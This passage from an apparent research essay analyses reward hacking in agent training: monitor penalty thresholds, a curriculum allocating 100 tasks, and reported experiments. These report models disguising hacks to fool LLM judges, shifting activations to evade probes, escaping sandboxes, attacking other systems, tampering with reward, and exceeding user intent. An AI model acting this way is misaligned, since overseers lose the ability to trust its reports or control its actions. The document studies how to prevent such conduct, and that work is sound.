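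On harder problems, the honest reward falls while the reward for cheating stays at 0.8. The table extends the calculation to other solve rates, assuming that cheating always works and all code compiles.

| Honest solve rate | Honest attempt earns | Cheating earns | Penalty needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.70 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
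| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.8 |

With a penalty of 3, cheating earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem the model solves less than 20 percent of the time. The average solve rate on Wong and colleagues' hard set was 20 percent before training, so the penalty was too small to remove the incentive to cheat on many of those problems at the start.

In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain from violating, multiplied by the reward for success and divided by the difference between the monitor's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. A penalty of 4 would be enough at every solve rate in the table, but only if the monitor stays accurate, and real monitors often don't. In runs penalized by an LLM judge, the judge's accuracy fell as the model learned to make its hacks look innocent. A block of explanation followed 29 percent of hacks in these runs, compared with 5 percent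 in unmonitored runs. If a monitor catches only half of the violations and still flags a tenth of honest attempts, the penalty needed at a solve rate of 35 percent doubles, from 2.4 to 4.9.

Larger penalties also have side effects. The more the monitor's penalty dominated the reward, the less models hacked, but the more their internal activations shifted in ways that evaded probes. In one setup, where the penalty was twice the reward for success, scaled to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40 percent of runs. Discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalizing them stopped the shift in activations, but models still found hacks that the probe had never recognized.

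Penalties are easier to apply to limits on searches, steps or calls. Software can count these exactly, so the penalty only has to exceed the gain from a violation. In the logistic example with c = 2, that gain is never more than 0.46 of the reward for success. The constraints for which premise 2 is true are therefore among the easiest to enforce.

### Whether to remove the conflict or train on it

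Filtering out impossible or cheatable tasks removes the conflict between reward and rules from training. Penalizing violations and rewarding honest reports keeps the conflict but gives the agent an incentive to obey the rules. Developers disagree about how much to rely on each approach, partly because an agent trained without pressure may not keep its constraints when it faces pressure later.

The best evidence for removing hackable environments comes from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. When training rewards cheating, the cheating can therefore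 spread far beyond the training tasks.

Rewarding good conduct elsewhere may not make up for this. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a 20-billion-parameter model a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on coding environments that rewarded hacking. The model still learned to hack, even when they mixed in training that rewarded it for following the rules. Monitors also caught fewer of its hacks than they did for a model without the rule training. The rule training did still reduce hacking on short writing tasks that looked nothing like the coding environments.

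These experiments show that conflict is dangerous when cheating earns more reward. They don't test training in which the agent faces the same temptation but earns more by resisting it. GPT-5's training on impossible tasks comes closest to such a test, and the model's lower deception rates are the best evidence for keeping some conflict. Anthropic also found evidence that alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking.

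Filtering training data also cannot remove broken tools, contradictory tests and missing permissions from the work that users will give an agent. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, its models had been told they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic has since added a pre-release test with a security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. An agent whose training excluded all such tasks would first encounter one in this test.

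However, success on known kinds of conflict does not show that the problem is solved. OpenAI described rewarding honest failure, and a year later it found that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in agentic coding more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Both approaches exclude tasks on which the agent can cheat undetected, because training on them can only reward the cheating. They differ only on tasks where the developer can reliably detect a violation, and the evidence favours keeping a small number of these. Anthropic uses both approaches, repairing or removing bad environments while expanding its alignment training. To test the question directly, a developer could train copies of one model with and without these detectable conflicts, then compare them on unfamiliar kinds of conflict.

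### Allocating 100 tasks

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate tasks and has measured the compliant pass rate of each in a sealed copy of its environment. Reviewers have found a loophole in 35 of the tasks. The developer has a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, and the penalty for a flag equals the reward for success. The table gives a reasonable allocation.

| Compliant pass rate | No known loophole | Loophole |
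|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 15: train, spread across the run | 5: train with the penalty |
| 20–80% | 30: train | 10: train with the penalty |
| Above 0 but below 20% | 15: train in large groups | 10: hold back until repaired |
| 0 | 5: split 3 into parts, use 2 for honest reports | 10: use 4 for honest reports, remove 6 |

This puts 84 tasks into training at once, while the developer holds back ten and removes six. The dividing line is 20 percent because, by the penalty calculation, cheating earns more reward than honest work below that level, despite the monitor. Of the five tasks without a loophole that the agent never solved, three have a known solution that keeps to the rules, so splitting them may let the agent solve them. The other two are impossible, as are the four cheatable tasks kept for honest reports. The developer chose those four because any tampering with them is certain to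 show up in the logs and will earn no reward.

We can estimate the effect by assuming that the four rows have pass rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and that cheating succeeds 95 percent of the time. Before any penalty, cheating on the 35 cheatable tasks offers a total gain of 22.75, of which 18, or 79 percent, comes from the 20 tasks in the bottom two rows. Removing those 20 from ordinary training loses only 6 percent of the honest learning signal, measured by reward variance. Also removing the ten borderline tasks would eliminate another 20 percent of the gain but lose 18 percent of the signal, so it makes more sense to keep them and rely on the penalty.

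The agent may not be able to tell the six tasks that reward honest reports from the 18 other hard tasks. Attempting all 24 would earn about 1.5 in total, while reporting all 24 as impossible would earn 6. The curriculum therefore also needs a penalty for false reports, and a penalty above 0.25 per false report makes attempting all 24 the better choice.

The developer loses the most by holding back the ten hard tasks. Reward variance understates their value, because they make up 40 percent of the tasks that the agent rarely solves, and training on such tasks is what extends its ability. The developer should repair the loopholes in these ten tasks first.
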